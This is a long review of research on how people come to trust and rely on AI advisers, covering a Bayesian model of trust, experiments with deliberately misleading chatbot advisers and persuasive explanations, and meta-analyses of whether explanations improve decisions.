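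Explaining why a system makes mistakes can also affect how people respond to them. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) showed students photographs of terrain and asked whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated detector. The students initially thought the detector was reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had told them why it might err (for example, because shading from a tree can look like a human figure). That explanation increased both their trust in the detector and their reliance on it.

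In this work, the explanation increased students' reliance on the detector even when that reliance was unwarranted. It gave them a reason to excuse the detector's errors but did not help them tell which detector to rely on. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites the work as showing that information about a system's errors helps people avoid relying on it too much or too little.

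### A simple model of learning from errors

A little probability theory shows how much an error ought to matter. Suppose an adviser has some fixed chance p of being right on each question, and the user does not know p. A convenient way to describe the user's beliefs about p is a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹ (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

The numbers a and b behave like counts of past successes and failures. If the user then sees s right answers and f wrong ones, Bayes' theorem multiplies the density by pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ. The result is another beta distribution, with a + s in place of a and b + f in place of b. If trust is the mean of this distribution, then

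trust = (a + s) / (a + b + s + f)

A user who starts with the equivalent of 8 successes and 2 failures has a trust of 8/10, or 0.80. Five errors that the user notices lower it to 8/15, or 0.53. Five unnoticed errors change neither count, so trust stays at 0.80. If the user mistakes those five errors for correct answers, trust rises to 13/15, or 0.87.

If trust starts at 0.80, one more success raises it to 0.82, while one failure lowers it to 0.73. After five errors, it takes 20 right answers in a row to return to 0.80. People who lose trust quickly and regain it slowly may therefore be reasoning quite well. Errors also lower trust less when the record is longer. Someone who has seen 80 successes and 20 failures also starts at 0.80, but five errors lower their trust only to 0.76.

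The model can also explain how the same person could show both appreciation and aversion. Suppose a user expects algorithms to be right 90% of the time but has hardly any experience of them, so this expectation carries the weight of only two observations (1.8 successes and 0.2 failures). The same user rates a human forecaster at 70%, based on ten observations. If each then makes one mistake, the algorithm's rating drops from 0.90 to 0.60 and the human's from 0.70 to 0.64, so the user switches from preferring the algorithm to preferring the human. This is only one possible account of what Dietvorst and colleagues saw.

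In the same terms, the students who knew why the detector erred may have given its errors less weight. If each of the five errors counts as half a failure, trust falls to 0.64 instead of 0.53.

### Five conversations with an adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that come close to testing this model. Each participant answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

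The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false. In the first four conversations, it was right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the person's original answer, and the researchers recorded how often the person switched.

The experiments differed in these ways:

- In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth question was one they had been very unsure about, and the adviser was right on it about half the time.
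- Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 students, who did not learn the correct answers.
- Experiment 3 assigned 420 students at random to get feedback or not, and to have a conversation or see a one-line hint that named an answer. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the adviser was always wrong about it.
- Experiment 4 used adults from an online panel, 263 of whom made decisions on the advice of either GPT-5 or another participant. Everyone got feedback. People had been confident about the fifth question, and the adviser was right on it about half the time.

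The table shows the share of people who switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question, grouped by the adviser's record on the first four.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
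| 3, AI conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In Experiment 3, the cleanest test, previously helpful assistants persuaded 67% of people to give up a correct answer when there was feedback, and previously unhelpful ones persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The comparison without feedback included only 97 people, so a small effect of the assistant's record could have gone undetected, but not one as large as the 46-point gap with feedback.

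The beta model predicts this pattern. If a user starts from 8 successes and 2 failures, four right answers raise trust to 0.86 and four wrong ones lower it to 0.57, but only if the user knows whether each answer was right. These figures represent beliefs about the adviser's accuracy. The rates at which people switched also depend on how sure they were of their own answers, so the two should not match.

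Switching in Experiment 3 was always a mistake, but sometimes a reasonable one. The helpful assistant had been right all four times, and feedback had shown the students that two of their own four confident answers were wrong. Across the experiments, people were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. Someone in that position has fair grounds to defer, but switching would still count as over-reliance under the hindsight scoring that Guo and colleagues criticized.

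The model fits less well when people had suspicions but got no feedback. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the assistant disagreed with people who got no feedback, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% if it was false. Those who had talked to an unhelpful assistant also rated it as more deceptive than the others rated a helpful one. Yet on the fifth question they followed their assistant's advice at least as often as the others did. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. In the model's terms, they would have rejected the advice without counting it as a failure.

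### Trust starts high

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. They had expected people to be wary at first and to defer only once an assistant had proved itself. But in Experiment 4, people deferred to GPT-5 in 83% of disagreements in their first conversation, compared with 50% for human advisers. GPT-5's rate was 90% after four right answers, which was not a significant rise, and 55% when it had been right only half the time.

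The evidence that trust falls after visible errors is stronger than the evidence that it never rises. The researchers used first conversations as a baseline, and GPT-5 was arguing for the truth in most of them, which made its early success look better. In a comparison that corrected for this, a helpful record raised its success from 74% to 90%, although the effect was weaker in another version of the analysis. Experiment 3 also suggests that a good record helps, since helpful assistants persuaded 67% of people who had seen proof that the assistants were right and 38% of those who had not. A good record probably does make people more likely to follow advice, but the effect can only be small when nearly everyone already follows it.

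Human advisers gained almost nothing from a good track record. They often did not know why the answer they were defending was right, and some made up facts to support it, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Feedback showed that their answers were correct, but this did not make up for their weak arguments. Language models could argue fluently for either side. When people had little confidence in their own answer, false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones.

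People sometimes kept following the advice despite clear evidence that the assistant had failed. In Experiment 1, students rated the assistant that had been wrong four times at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% of them still took its answer on the fifth question. That figure overstates the assistant's influence, because students were so unsure of the question that about 40% would have switched by chance. They also could not tell whether the assistant had made honest mistakes or was following instructions to mislead, and rated the two explanations almost equally. Outside the laboratory, a user who mistakes biased advice for honest error may only double-check the facts when it would be more sensible to stop using the adviser.

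### How far these results reach

The first three experiments used psychology students at one American university, with an average age of about 21. Experiment 4 had a broader sample but no group without feedback, so only the student experiments support the finding that people fail to adjust without feedback. Each person had five short conversations in one sitting, and in Experiment 1 the conversations averaged little more than a minute. Someone who uses an assistant for months sees far more of its work, including answers that contradict each other.

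People also either saw the right answer on the screen immediately or never learned it. Real outcomes are often late and ambiguous. A rejected job applicant cannot easily tell whether the chatbot's advice on the covering letter was to blame, and people never get any feedback on most of the answers chatbots give them.

Jones and colleagues did not pay people for accuracy, so some may not have tried very hard. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) suggests how much that matters. In its five experiments, 3,132 people could answer or decline difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Those with access to the advice hardly ever declined. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalized wrong ones, people sought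 and followed the advice less and got more answers right, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people who had no AI to consult. Similar incentives would probably have lowered the persuasion rates in Jones and colleagues' experiments without eliminating persuasion.

### Confident errors and recovery

The beta model counts every error equally, but some errors seem to reduce people's trust more than others. Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023) used a betting game in which people saw an AI's answer with its stated confidence and decided how much to bet on it. Just a few confident wrong answers damaged both trust and performance, and recovery was very slow. Right answers with low confidence did a different kind of harm. A confident error adds a failure to the count and also makes the next confident statement harder to interpret. A user who keeps separate counts for confident answers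 and low-confidence ones would need many more observations to repair the damage.

Not every study finds that bad advice does lasting harm to trust. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller gave 87 people a series of forecasting tasks with an adviser that was good overall but sometimes gave bad advice. Their results did not confirm algorithm aversion after the bad advice. Kim and colleagues cite Han and Ko (2025), who found that obvious errors sharply reduced trust, which later corrections partly restored. People may excuse a bad forecast from an otherwise good adviser as bad luck more readily than they excuse a confident wrong answer to a factual question.

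In experiments published in 2023 and 2024, Kahr and colleagues had participants estimate prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with the help of AI advice. Those with the more accurate model trusted and relied on it more. Reported trust grew over the 20 cases, and reliance did not decline. This is better evidence than five conversations that trust can build with experience, although 20 cases is still a small fraction of what a regular user would see.

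Experience can also mislead people. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five experiments with 1,351 people. In one of them, people with experience of the task tended to recommend the option that was better most of the time, even when it was worse on average. An investor might prefer an adviser that earns her 10 euros nine times and loses her 200 the tenth time, because it is usually right, even though she ends up 110 euros poorer. The beta model has the same weakness, since it tracks how often an adviser is wrong but not how serious each mistake is.

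### When an AI corrects a human adviser

Many people receive AI advice through a professional, which makes it less obvious who should gain or lose trust. Kim and colleagues had 157 people plan a course schedule with a human academic adviser in an online simulation. Some advisers worked alone, some chose to check the schedule with an AI, and some had an AI that monitored the session and flagged problems automatically. In half of the versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course, but every version ended with a correct schedule.

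The human adviser's mistake lowered people's trust in the adviser and their willingness to use that adviser again, even though the schedule they received was right. People did not trust the AI more for catching the mistake. Kim and colleagues interpret this to mean that people hold the human they deal with responsible.

The beta model may explain part of this result. If people start with a trust of 0.80 in both the human adviser and the AI, one error lowers trust in the adviser by 0.07, while one success raises trust in the AI by less than 0.02. That increase would be hard to detect in an experiment of this size. Testing repeated corrections might show whether trust in the AI eventually rises. The experiment also covered only human errors that an AI corrected. Patients may divide the blame differently when they see a doctor repeat an AI's error.

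### Influence without trust

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's in London, tested whether distrusting AI protects people from its bad advice. They ran three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people and published the results in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* in 2026. According to Antipov (2026), in *Ненавидите нейросети?*, a Russian news report on the work, participants first said whether they would prefer financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose the human. They then decided how much to invest, with real money at stake, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI, and could change the amount.

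In all three experiments, people took the AI's advice into account about as much as the human's. In one of them, the researchers also measured trust. People who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but when they got an AI adviser, they were no less influenced by it than other people were. Musso and Kappes think people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with whether a particular recommendation seems sensible.

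An earlier poster by Musso and Kappes (2023) describes two similar investment games, one with 138 people over 32 rounds and the other with 578 over 26. With that many rounds, the results are less likely to reflect the novelty of the first few recommendations.

The 2026 experiments did not test whether the advice was good, so they measure influence, not over-reliance. Random assignment also removed the protection people ordinarily have of being able to avoid asking an AI they distrust. The participants' stated preferences suggest that many would avoid it. That protection is weaker when a bank or an employer chooses the adviser, or when AI advice appears unrequested.

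In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) varied the quality of a chatbot's advice. People chose between two index funds, one of which was always cheaper overall, although the fees made this hard to see. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Participants earned more for better decisions, so they had a reason to be careful (University of Bayreuth, 2026). Telling them that the chatbot belonged to a bank with an interest in the outcome did not reduce its influence. Human advisers with a financial incentive to persuade had significantly less effect than the chatbot.

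High trust does not guarantee influence either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or decided without advice. They rated the chatbots as more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups. How much to give to charity depends largely on a person's own values, so an adviser's knowledge may matter less than it does in a choice between two funds.

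*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field study at a large European savings bank, where customers received investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI with a human banker who had the final say. Customers followed the advice more often when a banker was involved, especially for riskier investments. The banker's involvement mainly made the advice more appealing, and customers did not seem to believe that it made the advice better.

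## Do explanations improve decisions on average?

When people make better decisions with AI advice that includes an explanation, the improvement may come from the advice alone. To measure what the explanation adds, researchers have to compare the same advice with and without the explanation.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 students difficult visual puzzles, each a pattern with a missing panel to identify. The students first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation, either a heatmap or a few written sentences. They could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing the explanation. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation.

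The students' accuracy rose by almost 12 percentage points between the first and last measurements, but the whole gain came before they had seen any explanations, so comparing only those two figures could give the explanations undue credit. The explanations did raise the students' confidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average confidence hardly moved when they saw the AI's answer, then rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they saw the reasons for it.

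### Why comparison with unaided people flatters explanations

A hospital deciding whether to buy a system may reasonably compare explained advice with no advice. That comparison shows little about whether the explanations help, because it doesn't separate their effect from that of the AI's answers.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this weakness in much of the research that people cite in favour of explanations. In the experiments they reviewed, people generally did better with the AI's help than alone, but the AI did better still by itself. Four of their examples are:

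| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting income bracket (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting nutrition (accuracy) | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Predicting house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

When an AI is far more accurate than the people it advises, an explanation that only persuades them to follow the AI more often will still raise their scores. The people judging hotel reviews could have gained another 12 points by ignoring the explanations and copying the AI every time.

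### What the meta-analyses found

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI) in which people classified something with or without help. The experiments used different tasks, so Haag converted their results into standardised effect sizes. A standardised effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

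| Comparison | Effect on accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice against AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

The first comparison included about 4,600 people and the second about 7,700. If accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, explained advice would improve accuracy by about 5 points over no advice, but by less than 1 point over the AI's answer alone. The two figures come from partly different sets of experiments, so the difference between them isn't precise. They still suggest that most of the benefit comes from the answer rather than the explanation.

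Even the 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, or how far its methods could have distorted the result. For example, some researchers did not report how they assigned people to groups, and others dropped participants after assigning them. The benefit of adding explanations was 0.05 in the studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.28 in the four with a high risk. Without those four, the average fell to 0.07, and its confidence interval included zero. The interval's upper end was 0.15, so a large average benefit is also unlikely.

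The kind of explanation made no clear difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature weights, 0.07 for examples of similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which describe what would have to change for the AI to give another answer. Differences of that size could easily have arisen by chance.

Explanations are more strongly linked to trust than to accuracy. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19 between a system's explainability and users' trust in it. They call this "moderate" in the abstract, but it is weak by the scale they use in the paper, and it would account for less than 4% of the variation in trust. In a comparison of two equal-sized groups, it would correspond to a standardised effect of about 0.4, more than four times Haag's figure for accuracy. That conversion is rough because the 90 studies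 differ widely in design, and a correlation does not show that the explanations caused the trust. A company that tested its explanations only by asking users about trust could still mistake a more appealing system for a more useful one.

A harder test is whether a person and an AI together beat whichever of them is better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) applied this test to 106 experiments, most of them on decisions. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

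Performance did depend on who was better at the task to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 on average. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One research team had used the same experimental design for several tasks, and two of them illustrate the pattern. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI again 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

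Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. They fell short of the better of the two working alone, person or AI, by 0.35, although fewer than a tenth of the results allowed that comparison.

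In this newer set, experiments in which the AI gave explanations showed larger gains than the others, which seems to contradict Haag. But these were gains over unaided people, so they include the benefit of the AI's help as well as any benefit of the explanations. The analysis also compares different experiments, and those with explanations may have used better models or easier tasks. The researchers call this part of their work exploratory. Haag's estimate is the better guide to what explanations add, because the people in each of those comparisons did the same task with the same kind of help, apart from the explanation.

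### When the AI is no better than the person

People have little chance to improve on an AI that is much more accurate than they are. Bansal and colleagues therefore designed an experiment in which the AI and its users could both contribute. They recruited 1,626 people online for one of three tasks: deciding whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, or answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person, at 84% for the reviews and 65% for the logic questions.

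Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words or phrases, chosen by either software or one of the researchers. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument adapted from a test-preparation book. People received feedback after each decision and earned more for accurate work. The reviews also offered a bonus that people could not earn by copying the AI.

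On all three tasks, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone. With the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the words behind the answer were right 88% of the time. No form of explanation, including those a person had prepared, made people significantly more accurate than seeing the answer and confidence alone.

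On the beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw an argument for the AI's answer were more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so overall accuracy changed little. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, so they may have learned to take its arguments less seriously.

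Bansal and colleagues also tried giving arguments for both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with it less often on those questions, as the researchers had hoped, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve, because a person who doubts the AI's answer must still find the right one. Even so, 63% of the people given this version said the AI's assistance helped them on the logic questions, compared with 45% of those who saw only its answer and confidence.

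This was a demanding comparison, because stated confidence may already give people some of what an explanation would. Explanations might show a larger benefit over an answer presented alone. The next experiment tested this with explanations from a language model.

### Written explanations from a language model

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people make predictions from short descriptions of individuals. Half predicted whether an adult's income was above a threshold, and the other half whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, supplied predictions that were right roughly 70% of the time. Participants saw these predictions alone or with an explanation that the researchers had asked the model to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. Each combination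 of task and format had 40 participants.

People followed the AI significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only its prediction, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the formats. People who saw no explanation followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. Explanations led people to follow both more often, and the increase for wrong predictions was as large as for right ones, or in some cases larger.

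Accuracy did not fall as the explanations became more persuasive, although the researchers had expected it to. The extremely persuasive explanations seemed to convince fewer people than the neutral ones, perhaps because their language was so exaggerated. They also slowed people down, even though timing began only after the whole text had appeared.

GPT-4o was already out of date when the results came out. Marusich and colleagues generated explanations with newer models and found them similar enough to expect much the same outcome, but they did not test the newer explanations on people.

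### Visual puzzles and logic problems

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from Cohen and colleagues, who ran two further experiments after their study with 27 students. In the first of these, 100 students in five groups of 20 solved ten visual puzzles. One group had no help, and the other four saw an AI's answer, either alone or with a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option. The researchers chose the puzzles so that the AI got six of the ten right.

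Students without help were right 24.6% of the time, while those with help were right 53.5% to 60.5% of the time, depending on the group. The four groups with help did not differ significantly from one another, so the benefit again came from the answer rather than the explanation.

Students who saw written explanations caught 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw probabilities caught 37.5%. This gap does not establish that explanations make errors harder to catch or that probabilities make them easier to catch. With 20 students per group and four wrong answers each, the percentages represent 13 and 30 corrections out of 80. The differences in error recovery between the four groups fell just short of statistical significance at the usual .05 threshold (p = .055). The two groups also got their answers from different AI models, so the format may not have caused the gap.

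In the second experiment, 80 other students, again in groups of 20, answered ten logic problems from the LSAT with advice from ChatGPT-5. Six of its ten answers were right, as before.

| What students saw | Accuracy | Right advice followed | Wrong advice corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
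| With the AI's own explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Here the AI's explanations were clearly better than the answer alone. Students who read them followed more of the right advice and corrected more of the wrong advice. They were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 60% for the AI, but they still missed more than half of its errors.

The difference in accuracy is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of students, even with such small groups. The choice of problems is a bigger concern, because all the figures for wrong advice depend on just four, and ChatGPT-5 might explain its mistakes more transparently on those four than it usually would. The paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for error recovery, so one of the two may be a copying mistake.

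The two experiments differed in their AI models, the quality of their explanations and how informative the probabilities were, as well as in whether they used words or pictures. Cohen and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of these differences. Bansal and colleagues had used the same kind of logic question and found no benefit from explanations. Their explanations were at most two sentences long, and when Cohen and colleagues reused them as the expert explanations in their own experiment, they did much worse than ChatGPT-5's. A good explanation may therefore help a lot when people can check the argument, but establishing that will take a larger experiment with many more questions.

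### Pricing used cars

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, November 2026) shows how explanations can improve decisions without making people noticeably better at catching errors. In the experiment, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 assessed each car from its photographs and technical details, and its overall verdict was right for 75% of the cars. Some people saw only that verdict. Others also saw a written explanation, the model's separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, or both.

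| What people saw | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, all explained | 66.9% |

Across both versions, explanations raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is well above Haag's average. However, the result was significant only in a one-sided test, which checks for improvement but not for harm. The researchers had registered that test in advance.

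The gain came almost entirely from cars the AI judged correctly. People followed its correct verdicts 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overruled its wrong verdicts 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the AI was right on 75% of the cars, following it more often improved accuracy. But all four groups would have been more accurate if they had accepted every verdict.

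Showing the separate verdicts made people more likely to accept the AI's correct verdicts, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts they overruled, from 41.9% to 35.8%. If the AI had been right less than about 55% of the time, the same change in behaviour would have made people's decisions worse.

The damage occurred on cars where the AI's two separate verdicts agreed. People who could see the agreement overruled only 25.0% of the AI's errors on those cars, compared with 37.5% among people who could not. They apparently took the agreement as confirmation, but the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate when its verdicts agreed than when they conflicted. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so both could contain the same mistake. Showing people that the verdicts conflicted had practically no effect.

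Mishra and colleagues point out that the explanations described how the AI reached its verdict but gave no new evidence about the car. They compare their results with *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2018), the source of the house-price figures in the first table. That experiment varied how many facts a pricing model used and whether people could see its inner workings, then measured whether people could predict the model's output, how closely they followed it and whether they noticed its mistakes. Seeing how the model worked could make people less likely to notice large errors, because they focused on the model's reasoning instead of the house.

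### What the averages hide

An average effect close to zero could mean that explanations have very little effect, or that they help when the AI is right and hurt when it is wrong. Haag measured only overall accuracy, which cannot distinguish these possibilities. Results from Bansal and colleagues and from Marusich and colleagues favour the second, at least for some tasks.

Whether explanations do more good than harm depends on the AI's accuracy. *Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, tested an AI that was right only half the time. Two hundred people judged whether cars were worth more than $15,000, saw the AI's answer, and then decided again. About half of them also saw SHAP feature weights. People who found the AI more transparent switched more often both from wrong answers to right ones and from right answers to wrong ones, and the two associations were almost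 equally strong. Both associations rest on questionnaire ratings, so they do not prove that the explanations caused the switching. Over twelve cars, the average participant corrected 0.6 wrong answers by following the AI but gave up 1.0 right ones, so participants would have done better on average without its advice.

Averages also combine people who use advice in different ways. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, 30% of those who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and about 23% with persuasive ones. That drop was not statistically significant, but persuasive explanations could plausibly encourage people to defer to the AI, which would help weak decision-makers and hold back strong ones.

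Haag's meta-analysis leaves out some possible benefits of explanations. Haag excluded experiments in which people saw explanations only after deciding, as a way to learn for next time, and did not count the time people took or the effort they made. An explanation that halved the time needed to check a loan application without changing accuracy would be valuable to a busy lender, but it would appear in the meta-analysis as a failure.

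Haag also could not test whether the explanations' validity mattered, because most studies either did not report it or varied too little in it. The average therefore combines the effects of sound and misleading explanations, and it could be close to zero even if the sound ones helped a good deal.

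## What happens when an explanation is wrong or misleading?

Roughly 5–15% of the explanations in Mayne and colleagues' tests were highly misleading. To measure how such explanations affect people's decisions, an experiment has to vary the correctness of the explanation separately from the correctness of the advice.

*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2024) did this with 136 people who identified birds from photographs. Each person saw twelve birds, three for each of the four combinations. The examples below resemble those in the experiment.

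| Advice | Explanation | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The AI correctly names a Nashville warbler and shows three photographs of Nashville warblers | The person ignores good advice anyway |
| Right | Wrong | It correctly names a Nashville warbler but shows three other species | The person rejects good advice, or accepts it for a bad reason |
| Wrong | Right | It calls a Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler and shows three orange-crowned warblers | The matching photographs make the error convincing |
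| Wrong | Wrong | It makes the same mistake but shows three Tennessee warblers | The person misses the clue that something is wrong |

In this scheme, an explanation counts as right if it fits the species the AI named, even when the AI named the wrong one. An explanation that supports the AI's advice can therefore count as right without being true of the bird in the photograph.

Few researchers have studied wrong explanations. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) sorted 26 earlier studies into the same four cases, and only five of the studies included wrong explanations.

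### Right advice with a wrong explanation

In the bird experiment, people first named each bird on their own, then saw the AI's answer with an explanation and answered again. For about half, the explanation was a short written description of the bird's features, and for the others it was three similar photographs. A wrong description contained a factual error, such as a grey head on a species without one. A wrong set of photographs had at least two birds of some other species. A short identification test divided participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts.

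When non-experts had the wrong answer and the AI had the right one, they were 26 percentage points less likely to switch to the AI's answer if the photographs didn't match it. Among experts, the gap was 16 points and was borderline significant. For non-experts, errors in the written descriptions made only a 3-point difference, which could easily be chance. Anyone can see that three photographs show three different birds, but it takes some knowledge of warblers to notice that a cerulean warbler should not have a grey head.

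A wrong explanation can therefore cause under-reliance, because people take it as a sign that the advice is wrong too. However, Morrison and colleagues had no group that saw the advice without an explanation, so part of the 26-point gap may have arisen because the matching photographs made the advice more persuasive.

Wrong explanations reduced accuracy mainly among non-experts. With photographs, their final accuracy across right and wrong advice was 49.3% when the explanations were right and 36.7% when they were wrong. With written descriptions, it was 48.8% and 42.9%. Whichever explanations they saw, experts did better than the AI, which was right half the time.

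Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, reanalysed data from the same 136 people with a different statistical model. They also found that correct explanations made people more likely to accept correct advice, and that the effect was stronger among non-experts. Because the participants were the same, this result checks the first analysis but does not add independent evidence.

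Spitzer and colleagues report a similar result from a study by Cabitza and colleagues (2024) that used logic puzzles, in which people relied on the AI inappropriately when its explanation did not match its advice.

Morrison and colleagues also varied how assertive the explanations sounded. Some included words such as "definitely" and "clearly", some included hedges such as "might be" or "appears to be", and some had neither. The wording had no detectable effect on reliance. Marusich and colleagues likewise found that exaggerated language did not persuade people. But adding a word or two changes the tone only slightly, and several paragraphs of unhedged argument from a language model might have more effect.

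When the researchers asked participants which tone they preferred, 31 of the 136 said it should depend on how confident the AI was. One pointed out that some of the wrong identifications had come with assertive explanations, which could mislead users.

### What people learn from a false explanation

Suppose a student asks an AI about a photograph of a cathedral. The AI correctly calls it Gothic but gives its round arches as the reason, when Gothic arches are typically pointed. The student identifies this building correctly but may then mistake a Romanesque church for a Gothic one, because Romanesque arches are round.

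Spitzer and colleagues tested whether this kind of harm occurs. They had 160 people classify buildings by architectural style, first alone, then with or without an AI's help, then alone again. One group got no help, and the other three got correct advice. Of these three, one saw no explanation, one saw a correct explanation and one saw a false explanation. At the end, people described in their own words how to recognise the styles. ChatGPT scored these descriptions, and its scores agreed well with those of two human coders.

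| What people saw | Accuracy with the AI | Accuracy alone afterwards | Score for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% (alone) | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer with correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer with false explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

While the AI was available, people who saw false explanations were less accurate than people who saw correct ones, but not significantly less accurate than people who saw only the AI's answer. Most people followed the AI's advice whatever explanation came with it.

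The clearest harm appeared in the descriptions. People who had read false explanations scored 7.8 points lower for reasoning than people who had seen only the answers, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They also scored lower than the other two groups, but those differences could be due to chance. Correct explanations did not raise reasoning scores above the answer-only group's, so the experiment gives better evidence that false explanations interfere with learning than that correct ones help it.

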